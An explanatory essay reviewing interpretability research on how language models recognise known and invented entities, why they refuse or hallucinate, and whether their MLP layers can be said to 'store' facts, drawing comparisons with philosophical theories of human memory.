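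Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The unknown group therefore consists of real entities, the first kind in the table. The researchers acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail on the few they tested.

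For each latent, they compared how often it was active at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent that is active for 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two rates. For latents that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. To find general latents, they excluded those that were often active on random text and ranked the rest by their lowest score across the four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, with 26 layers, the scores peaked at about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best latents in Llama 3.1 8B were also in the middle layers.

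In the smaller Gemma model, one latent in the top pair is active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the other is active for Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". The second also responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". An associative memory could easily match a near-miss to the stored key, so these examples suggest that the model distinguishes some similar names. They are only examples, though, and the separation scores come from real entities.

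A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often the top latents were active.

| Top latent for | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entities | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Known entities | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity latent stayed inactive for nearly half of the new songs, so a single latent is an incomplete detector. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training data, for instance as the names of older songs.

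Ferrando and colleagues argue that the latents do not reflect how predictable a token is. Predictability could explain the latents' activity because "Jordan" is a likely word after "Michael", while the last part of an unfamiliar name is usually hard to predict. But in ordinary text, the activity of the latents hardly correlated with token probability. For the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067.

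That correlation of 0.067 is less reassuring than it looks, because the latent was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that rare can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, the correlation equals the difference in average probability between "on" and "off" tokens, in standard deviations, times √(0.006 × 0.994), or about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 therefore means that the "on" tokens were nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the others. For the unknown-entity latent the correlation was zero, so predictability is a poor explanation there. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable.

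### Making a model refuse or invent

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues added them to its activations:

x_new = x + αd

where d is a latent's direction and α sets the strength. They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message, and then counted refusals on 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. It could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. The unaltered model declined to give a birth date for the invented Wilson Brown, but with this direction added it called him a baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

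The researchers used large interventions, setting α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation it was added to. They compared the results with those from ten random latents at the same strength, but steering this strong can still take a model well outside its normal states. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where Leo Barnhorst was born. It refused at strengths from 200 to 400, and at 800 it responded as if the question were about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

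Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model normally depends on it. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along d:

W_new = W − Wddᵀ

Removing the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse far less often. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and adding the known-entity direction in Llama did not reduce refusals at all. Across the three models, there is more evidence that the unknown-entity direction promotes refusal than that the known-entity direction prevents it.

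The directions also affect how much the model attends to the subject. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching between known and unknown entities and found the familiar sequence in Gemma, where early attention assembles the name and later heads extract attributes. Two later heads attended more to the last token of the name when the entity was known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it for unknown ones.

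They checked the attention results against ten random latents in each model. The known-entity direction raised average attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The top unknown-entity direction lowered it more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten did in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it outperformed only one random latent, though the second-best direction did much better.

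A follow-up post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the output of the MLPs, and found features for recognised entities spread over layers 4 to 10. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this false answer. The "known" signal therefore seems to mark that the model has associations for a name, whether or not they are true.

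### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder that has 30 million features across all layers. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features raise or lower one another and the output. Because the replacement is imperfect, they tested the graph by changing the features in the original model.

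The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. In the graph for the second prompt, features related to sport still promoted the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

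The "can't answer" features receive input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the refusal. The following invented numbers show how these effects could combine.

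| Question | Push to refuse | Inhibition by known-entity features | Net push to refuse | Push for the best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 5 | −5 | 0 | 7 | Basketball |
| Batkin's sport | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Refusal |
| Batkin's sport, with known-entity features switched on | 5 | −5 | 0 | 2 | Some sport |
| A paper by Karpathy | 5 | −3 | 2 | 3 | A wrong paper |

The third row corresponds to an actual experiment. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

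The fourth row describes a hallucination that occurred without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse.

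In this case, the model recognises the person's name but either lacks the answer or can't access it. A familiar name can suppress refusal even when the model can't supply the requested fact, because the recognition signal concerns the person rather than that fact. The model then draws a plausible answer from its associations, much as "Chicago" is a plausible birthplace for Obama. This is one example, and the question had true answers, so it doesn't show what happens when no true answer exists.

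Some results didn't fit the proposed circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse on the Jordan prompt, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method treats attention patterns as fixed, its graph can't show recognition changing how much attention the subject receives, an effect Ferrando and colleagues observed.

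### What chat training adds

Chat training seems to use a recognition signal that the base model already has. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma, which was trained only to predict text, and the same directions affected refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The comparison in Claude is less direct, because Lindsey and colleagues got "Pickleball" from the finished model by leaving out the chat format, not from a base model. It does show that, with the same weights, the model can guess in one format and refuse in another.

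Lindsey and colleagues attribute guessing to the training objective of predicting text. After "plays the sport of", training text almost always names a sport. Suppose that for names the model doesn't recognise, the next word is "soccer" half the time and "basketball" or "tennis" a quarter of the time each. A model that predicts these probabilities has the lowest possible average loss. If it instead gave half of its probability to "unknown", which never appears there in the training text, and halved the other probabilities, its average loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69.

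Chat training can reward the same behaviour if it scores answers only as right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125 points, so declining to answer scores higher.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of chat models about people of varying prominence. Some models often refused when the person was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model recognises the names, since it may lack a working mechanism for refusing when it doesn't recognise one.

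Larger models can often tell made-up entities from real ones when tested directly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured the extent to which Llama 3.3 70B treated each of 156 candidate entities as real. The model's ratings fell on the correct side of the cut-off for 151. Four of the five misses were invented entities, and the fifth was a fictional one that the model treated as roughly half real. The test used selected entities and did not ask for facts about them, so it doesn't measure how often the model would invent an answer.

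### Some questions invite invention more than others

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that the kind of fact requested affects whether a model answers, so recognition of the subject can't be the only factor. They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about them. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found no matching real subject for 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts, so nearly every specific answer counted as a hallucination.

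They suspected that models invent answers most readily when one simple map connects subjects to objects. For each relation, they used real subject-object pairs to fit

ô = Ws + b

where s is the subject's vector and ô is the predicted vector of the object. They then tested the map on pairs they had held out and measured how much closer it moved the vector to the true object:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

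If the subject's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the object's and the mapped vector has 0.8, the gain is 0.7.

All four models invented answers more often for relations with a larger gain, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For the country of a landmark, the gain was 0.94, and one model answered that the invented Tedoso Hall was in the United States. For a company's chief executive, the gain was only 0.62, and models were more likely to decline to answer. The correlation was also positive in models with 24 billion parameters (0.90) and 123 billion parameters (0.58).

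A linear map would help explain this, because it returns a vector for any subject, including one the model has never encountered. The constant b and the typical values of s could place that vector among the countries even if the vector doesn't identify a particular landmark. On questions about real subjects, relations with a larger gain also had more correct answers, and their wrong answers were more often of the right type. One false answer named Nike as the maker of a camera accessory. The father relation was less linear, and a model asked about the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father made up the name Salomon Menuhin.

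So the same structure may support both recall and invention. But this evidence is correlational, and Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the map. A country is also easier to guess than a person's name, because there are far fewer countries and some are much more common answers. Linearity still mattered after the researchers accounted for several properties of the possible answers, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. Invented landmarks may also sound more real than invented companies. When Lu and colleagues controlled for ratings of how real the names seemed, the correlation across models and relations remained about 0.7.

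The same pattern appeared in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.81, which complicates the division between base and chat models. Since the researchers measured invented answers as a share of inventions and refusals combined, the base model must have declined some questions. Chat training may therefore strengthen a tendency to refuse that base models already have in some settings.

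### One answering pathway with a gate

These findings suggest that the model may use the same pathway to answer questions whether or not it has learned the fact, and that a recognition signal may control whether the answer gets through. The Michael Batkin experiment fits this account, since the model named a sport once the researchers suppressed its refusal. The Karpathy example also fits, because recognition let a wrong answer through.

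The account needs some changes for unfamiliar names, because the model uses the subject differently in recall and invention, which a difference only at a final gate would not explain. Attention to the name is weaker for unknown entities, and in Cheang and colleagues' experiments, unassociated hallucinations depended much less on the subject than correct answers did. In a base model, there may be no refusal for the recognition signal to suppress, but the signal can still affect how strongly the model attends to the name.

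The pathways probably share the later processing of the question. Earlier work on additive recall found that the relation raises the scores of many answers of the right type, and the subject adds to the scores of its own attributes. Suppose the relation adds 3 to the scores of three sports, and Michael Jordan's name adds another 4 to basketball. Basketball then gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or about 96%, of their combined probability. If a name adds nothing, each sport gets a third. Opening the gate for such a name would lead the model to answer, but the answer would come from the relation and the rest of the prompt, which would explain why Batkin's sport seemed random.

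A real but obscure person could fall between these cases. Leo Barnhorst's name may activate a few associations that are too weak to determine the answer. The model might treat a near-miss such as "Michael Joordan" either as an unfamiliar name or as a misspelling. If it answered with Jordan's sport, it would be using an association it had learned about the real player, so recall and error would share much more than a response format.

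There is also some evidence of a signal related more to the answer than to the person. Ferrando and colleagues searched a chat version of the first Gemma 2B for latents that differed between right and wrong answers, excluding refusals. The best latent, read just before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. This kind of signal could indicate that the model lacks a fact about a familiar person. But the wrong answers were about both known and unknown entities, so part of the score may come from unfamiliar names.

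### The comparison that is missing

Researchers would have to measure the output of middle-layer MLPs at an invented name to find out whether they add anything specific for it. A brief literature search found no study that compares enrichment for invented names with enrichment for closely matched real ones. Saynova and colleagues traced invented subjects and found no clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs, but they did not pair these names with real ones. Only the prompts about invented subjects contained superficial cues, so they differed from the exact-recall prompts in more than whether the subject existed.

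Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, comes closer to a matched comparison but looks at a later position. He ran the open model Phi-2 on pairs of similar prompts, subtracted one vector from the other and applied the logit lens to the difference. One pair asked what Nikola Tesla and the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche had invented. Near the end of the model, the Tesla side of the difference favoured words such as "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side gave only fragments of the name. The model still credited Vogelkirche with the "first practical electric motor".

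The result held in three more pairs whose names had the same number of tokens. In another example, the model gave an invented Mount Silverhorn a height of about 2,800 metres with almost as much certainty as it gave the real height of Mount Cook. The entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the model is more certain, was 2.36 for the invented mountain and 2.14 for the real one. Related words, such as "volcano" and "climbers", again appeared only for the real mountain.

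This fits the idea that an invented name contributes little beyond itself. However, Tuomi reports only the most illustrative of his readings, and he did not test the comparisons of real and invented names by changing activations, though he did so for some other cases. He also read the vector at the last token of the prompt, after attention had acted, so the results can't separate weak enrichment from weak extraction. An association may also be present without reaching the top of a logit-lens list.

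*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measures how much more strongly the MLP output at the last subject token favours words associated with that subject than words associated with other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the excess for words from Wikipedia was 0.23 at layer 30 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.29). This measure could help with invented people too. They have no Wikipedia pages, but researchers could let the model write several short biographies of each person and use the recurring words instead. The comparison words should come from biographies of invented people with similar-sounding names, so that a preference for Japanese cities after a Japanese name doesn't count as an association with one person.

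A controlled experiment would use the same relation and wording for well-known people, obscure people, invented people and near-misses of famous names. The names would have to match in token count and apparent origin. Using a model with public training data, such as Olmo, would let researchers check that the invented names never appeared in that data. Researchers would also need to separate right answers from wrong ones for the well-known people.

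For an invented person, causal tracing would have to track whatever answer the model gave, because there is no correct one. Researchers would also have to report the raw effects, because a normalised score alone could hide that the model hardly used the name.

The last step would be to set the recognition signal for the invented names to the level found for real ones, then repeat the tracing. If recognition is the main difference, attention to the name and the effect of restoring the MLP outputs there should both resemble the results for real names. If attention to the name rises but restoring the MLP outputs still makes little difference, the MLPs have no association to supply.

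## Whether "storing" is the right word

The papers that started this debate use the word "store" loosely. Meng and colleagues begin by asking where a language model stores its facts, but their answer concerns "factual associations". Garcia and colleagues still described MLPs as a site of factual storage in 2026. Cheang and colleagues define correct answers as knowledge that the model has "reliably stored", and false ones as products of associations or guessing. Yet in their Obama example, the same link to Chicago produces both a true answer and a false one, so it is hard to see why the model would be storing something in one case and not in the other.

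### The case against the word

The argument that MLPs don't store facts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The process that gives a model true attributes of a subject also gives it false ones, and attributes of people who don't exist.
2. A store can't return what nobody put into it.
3. So this process isn't reading from a store, even when the answer is true.

The claim that recall and hallucination share a single process has much better support for familiar subjects than for invented ones. Associated hallucinations involve much the same components and steps as correct answers. For unfamiliar names, the model seems to rely less on the subject and more on the rest of the question.

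The argument against "storing" needs cases where the normal recall process returns an answer that training never supplied, and neither invented nor familiar people clearly provide them. Training never supplied answers about invented people, but the model seems to produce those answers by a different process. False answers about familiar people come from much the same process as correct ones, but training may have supplied them, as with Obama and Chicago.

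A model could store an association between Obama and Chicago without storing any false fact about his birth. The association would be like an index card that reads "Obama: Chicago" and doesn't explain the connection. If a clerk reads out the card when asked for Obama's birthplace, the answer is wrong, but it still comes from a store.

Answers that blend several learned associations better support the argument against the word "storing", because they need not appear anywhere in the training text. But they also undermine the argument's premise that a store returns only what was put into it, because a store that compresses its contents can return things that were never put in.

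### A store that accepts too much

A Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program calculates a few positions from it and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program calculates its positions the same way and accepts the item if those bits are all 1.

Suppose "Space Needle, Seattle" sets positions 2 and 5, and "Eiffel Tower, Paris" sets positions 3 and 7. If "Space Needle, Paris" maps to positions 2 and 7, the filter accepts it too, although nobody added it. The filter still stores information about the set, since it accepts every added pair and, unless it is too full, rejects most others.

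*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It considers random facts, which a model can't infer from any pattern, and treats memorising them as a membership test in which the memory gives each plausible claim a score. If facts are rare among plausible claims, the memory needed per fact depends on how much the scores of facts differ from those of non-facts, as measured by the KL divergence. For a filter that accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, this gives the classical minimum of log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

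For illustration, suppose there are 1 million facts among 1 billion plausible claims. Counting the possible sets of facts gives these approximate limits:

| Type of memory | Minimum size | Facts accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11.4 million bits | 1 million | None |
| Accepts 1% of false claims | 6.6 million bits | 1 million | 10 million |
| Accepts no false claims but forgets some facts | 6.6 million bits | At most 630,000 | None |

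Accepting 1% of the false claims saves about two fifths of the space, but the memory then accepts ten false claims for every true one. To avoid this without using more space, it would have to forget more than a third of the facts. Guo and Li prove that, when capacity is limited, the optimal strategy is to give some non-facts high confidence rather than to abstain or forget, even with perfect training data.

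Their theorem concerns an idealised setting, although they report that hallucinations persisted in tests on synthetic and real-world data. Judging whether a claim is true is also a different task from completing a sentence, so the theorem doesn't explain how an MLP arrives at a particular birthplace. But a Bloom filter is enough to refute the general premise that a store can return only what was put into it.

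The conclusion doesn't follow either, because one memory can return some stored items intact and blend others. Hoover and colleagues designed a network that does both. When it returns a stored pattern, the fact that another query would have produced a mixture is no reason to deny that it retrieved the pattern.

What remains of the argument still shows that a confident answer doesn't prove a matching statement was in the training data. It also counts against the idea that a model copies answers from separate files, because the contents of separate files wouldn't blend.

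### The case for the word

The best argument for storage starts from facts that a model can't work out. A person's birthplace rarely follows from anything else about them. If a model reliably names the birthplaces of thousands of people when it can't get the answers from the prompt or a search tool, its weights must contain that information.

Suppose that each of 10,000 people is equally likely to have been born in any of 1,000 cities. To name every birthplace correctly, a model needs at least 10,000 × log₂ 1,000, or about 100,000, bits of information. Dugan and colleagues use the same kind of counting for their lower bound on the size of a fact-storing MLP.

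The argument depends on the answers being reliable and hard to guess. Random guessing would give the right city for about 10 of the 10,000 people. If names alone narrowed the choice to 50 equally likely cities, the model would need only 5.6 bits per person instead of 10, plus what it had learned about names in general. Astrid Lindgren's name may suggest her country of birth so strongly that the model has very little to memorise.

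This is strong evidence that models store information, but it applies to the model as a whole. The information could be in the MLPs, the attention weights or the token vectors. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLPs stored nearly as much as those with them. To show that a particular block supplies the information, researchers need evidence like that from the athlete study, which narrowed the source of the players' sports to a stack of five MLPs.

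The argument also doesn't show that the model stores facts as separate items. Suppose we record the numbers 7 and 5 by writing down only their sum, 12, and their difference, 2. We can recover both numbers, because (12 + 2)/2 = 7 and (12 − 2)/2 = 5, but neither is written down. If we change the 12 to 14, we get 8 and 6, so changing one entry alters both numbers. Similarly, when a weight matrix superposes thousands of associations, they can be recovered even though none has its own entry, and changing one entry alters many of them.

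The forum post *Locating and Editing Knowledge in LMs* accepts that models may store facts in this distributed way and concludes that it is fruitless to look for their location. That doesn't follow, because a fact can be spread across a whole matrix and still be in one layer rather than another.

### Four meanings and five cases

"Store" can mean at least four different things:

- **Carrying information.** If the training data had stated a different fact, the weights would have been different in a way that changed the answer.
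- **Holding a discrete record.** Some part of the weights belongs to this fact alone, so that one could delete it without affecting other facts.
- **Being at a definite place.** Researchers can identify the layer or block whose weights supply the information.
- **Holding something as true.** The model relies on the claim across different wordings and in further inferences, and doesn't merely repeat it in one context.

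The sheet with 12 and 2 carries information about the number 7 at a definite place, but it has no discrete record of 7. A model could also have discrete records of a fact but no single place for it, if several layers each held a separate record.

These meanings of "storing" give different results for different kinds of answer. Researchers haven't tested every combination, so some entries in the table are judgements based on indirect evidence.

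| Case | Carries information? | Discrete record? | Definite place? | Held as true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised birthplace | Yes | Probably not | At best a range of layers | Often, but not in every context |
| Misconception learned from text | Yes, about what people write | Probably not | Probably as for a true fact | Possibly |
| Guess from a name | About such names, not this person | No | Only for the general pattern | Not as a fact about this person |
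| Fact inserted by editing | Yes, about the edit | Nearly | Yes | Only partly |
| Blend of two similar people | About each person, not the blend | No | Only for its parts | Unclear |

A model that has often read the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains may learn it in the same way as it learns a person's birthplace, and nothing in its weights need mark the misconception as false. "Stores a fact" is like "knows" in that whether it applies depends partly on whether the claim is true. "Stores a claim" or "stores an association" avoids that problem. The model has probably also read articles that debunk the misconception, so whether it treats the claim as true may depend on the wording of the question.

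It is debatable whether a model's weights have failed at their task when the model repeats a misconception. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a proposal by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, which gives a model's internal states the function of representing particular things. On this view, using such a state for something else is an error. But training on text selects for accurate prediction of that text. If many authors repeat a misconception, weights that reproduce it may be doing what training selected them to do, although the answer is false.

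The definition of carrying information gives a clear test for telling a stored fact from a guess based on a name. If Lindgren had been born in Norway and the training texts had recorded this, a model that had memorised her birthplace would output "Norway", while one that relied only on her name would still output "Sweden". Both models are right about the real Lindgren, but only the one that memorised her birthplace has stored a fact about her.

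A fact inserted with ROME comes closest to a discrete record. Researchers know which matrix they changed, and they could remove the edit by subtracting the term they added. The record isn't fully discrete, because the added term also changes the outputs for similar subjects.

After an edit, a model often fails to draw the inferences it would draw if it held the new fact as true. Yao and colleagues, as described by Niu and colleagues, tested whether edits carry over to related questions. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, for example, the model should say he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed about 50% of these tests, compared with about 90% of tests that only reworded the original statement. An edited fact can therefore be much easier to locate than to use in further inferences.

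Suppose a model blends two senators, representing them so similarly that it gives one the other's birthplace, or a third city that it associates weakly with both. It produced the answer from information it had learned about each senator, but it never learned the resulting claim. It therefore makes more sense to say that it stored the information behind the error than the error itself.

### Encode, associate or compute

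Some researchers prefer other verbs. Beckmann and Queloz often say that MLPs "encode" facts, and they compare an MLP to a switchboard whose wiring connects features. "Encode" doesn't suggest a separate file for each fact, and it works well for superposed information. But the fact that information is encoded, like a successful probe, is little evidence that the model uses it.

Beckmann and Queloz also make a stronger claim than the word "encode" requires. They distinguish sentences that are only likely sequences of words from sentences that reflect an internal model of how things are connected, and they regard the latter kind as showing a form of understanding. They add that understanding depends on connections that exist in the world. The link between Obama and Chicago is real, but the model can still use it to answer the wrong question, so encoding a real connection is not enough for a correct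 answer.

"Associate" fits the Obama example better. An association can be strong or weak, work in only one direction, and contribute to both true and false answers. Niu and colleagues' "token expression patterns" is similar but suggests that the links are between words. That seems too narrow for models in general, since ROME's edits usually still worked when the prompt was reworded, and the model in the athlete study could derive a player's sport from his name before processing the request for it. "Associate" also leaves out how one of a subject's many associations is selected, which depends on the relation and on later layers.

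"Compute" is always accurate, because an MLP calculates its output anew for every input. But looking something up is also a computation, so "compute" conflicts with "store" only if it means working out an answer from a general rule. A short procedure can use such a rule to multiply all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but a procedure that gives 810,000 people's arbitrary birthplaces, each chosen from 1,000 equally likely cities, must contain about 10 bits per person.

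The most accurate short description may be that models store associations in their weights and compute answers from them. This keeps the conclusion of the argument about birthplaces without implying that the associations are separate or true. Applying the description to MLPs still requires evidence that the associations are in MLP weights and not elsewhere.

### The same dispute about human memory

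Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether remembering requires a stored trace. On C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's 1966 causal theory, a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, now represent it, and have a memory trace that connects the two. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) illustrates this with Roger, who sees a magic show, loses all memory of his past in an accident, and then invents a story that happens to match the show exactly. He isn't remembering, just as a model that guesses Lindgren's country from her name isn't recalling a fact about her. Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering is a kind of imagining and doesn't need a trace of the particular event. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016), his test is instead whether the process is reliable. By that standard, a model's answer would count as recall if the process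 behind it usually gave correct answers, whether or not the model had stored that fact.

Sarah Robins defends a position between these two. Robins (2016) discusses an experiment in which people study a list of related words that includes "juice" but not "fruit". Many later claim to recognise "fruit" as often as words that were on the list, though they correctly reject "radio". She calls this misremembering, an error that depends on information the person has retained. Associated hallucinations are similar in structure, because the model answers "Chicago" due to something it has learned about Obama. But in *Representing the past* (2016), Robins argues that the causal theory can't be right if traces are distributed, because such traces don't let us track which experience led to which memory. Weights shaped by many training sentences raise the same difficulty. *The Constructive Trace Theory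 of Memory*, a doctoral thesis, offers a definition that suits them better, in which a trace is a capacity to produce representations and the cue and surrounding conditions influence the result.

The comparison is limited because these theories mostly concern events a person has experienced. If a friend tells Roger about the show after his accident, philosophers call this relearning, not remembering. A language model learns about Obama only from text, so it has no original experience to remember, and its recall is closer to human memory for facts. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that would be impossible with a person. They could train a second copy on the same data without the sentences that give someone's birthplace, then compare the answers. If only the original model named the right city, that would be good evidence that it had learned the fact from those sentences, even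 if nobody could say which weights contained it.
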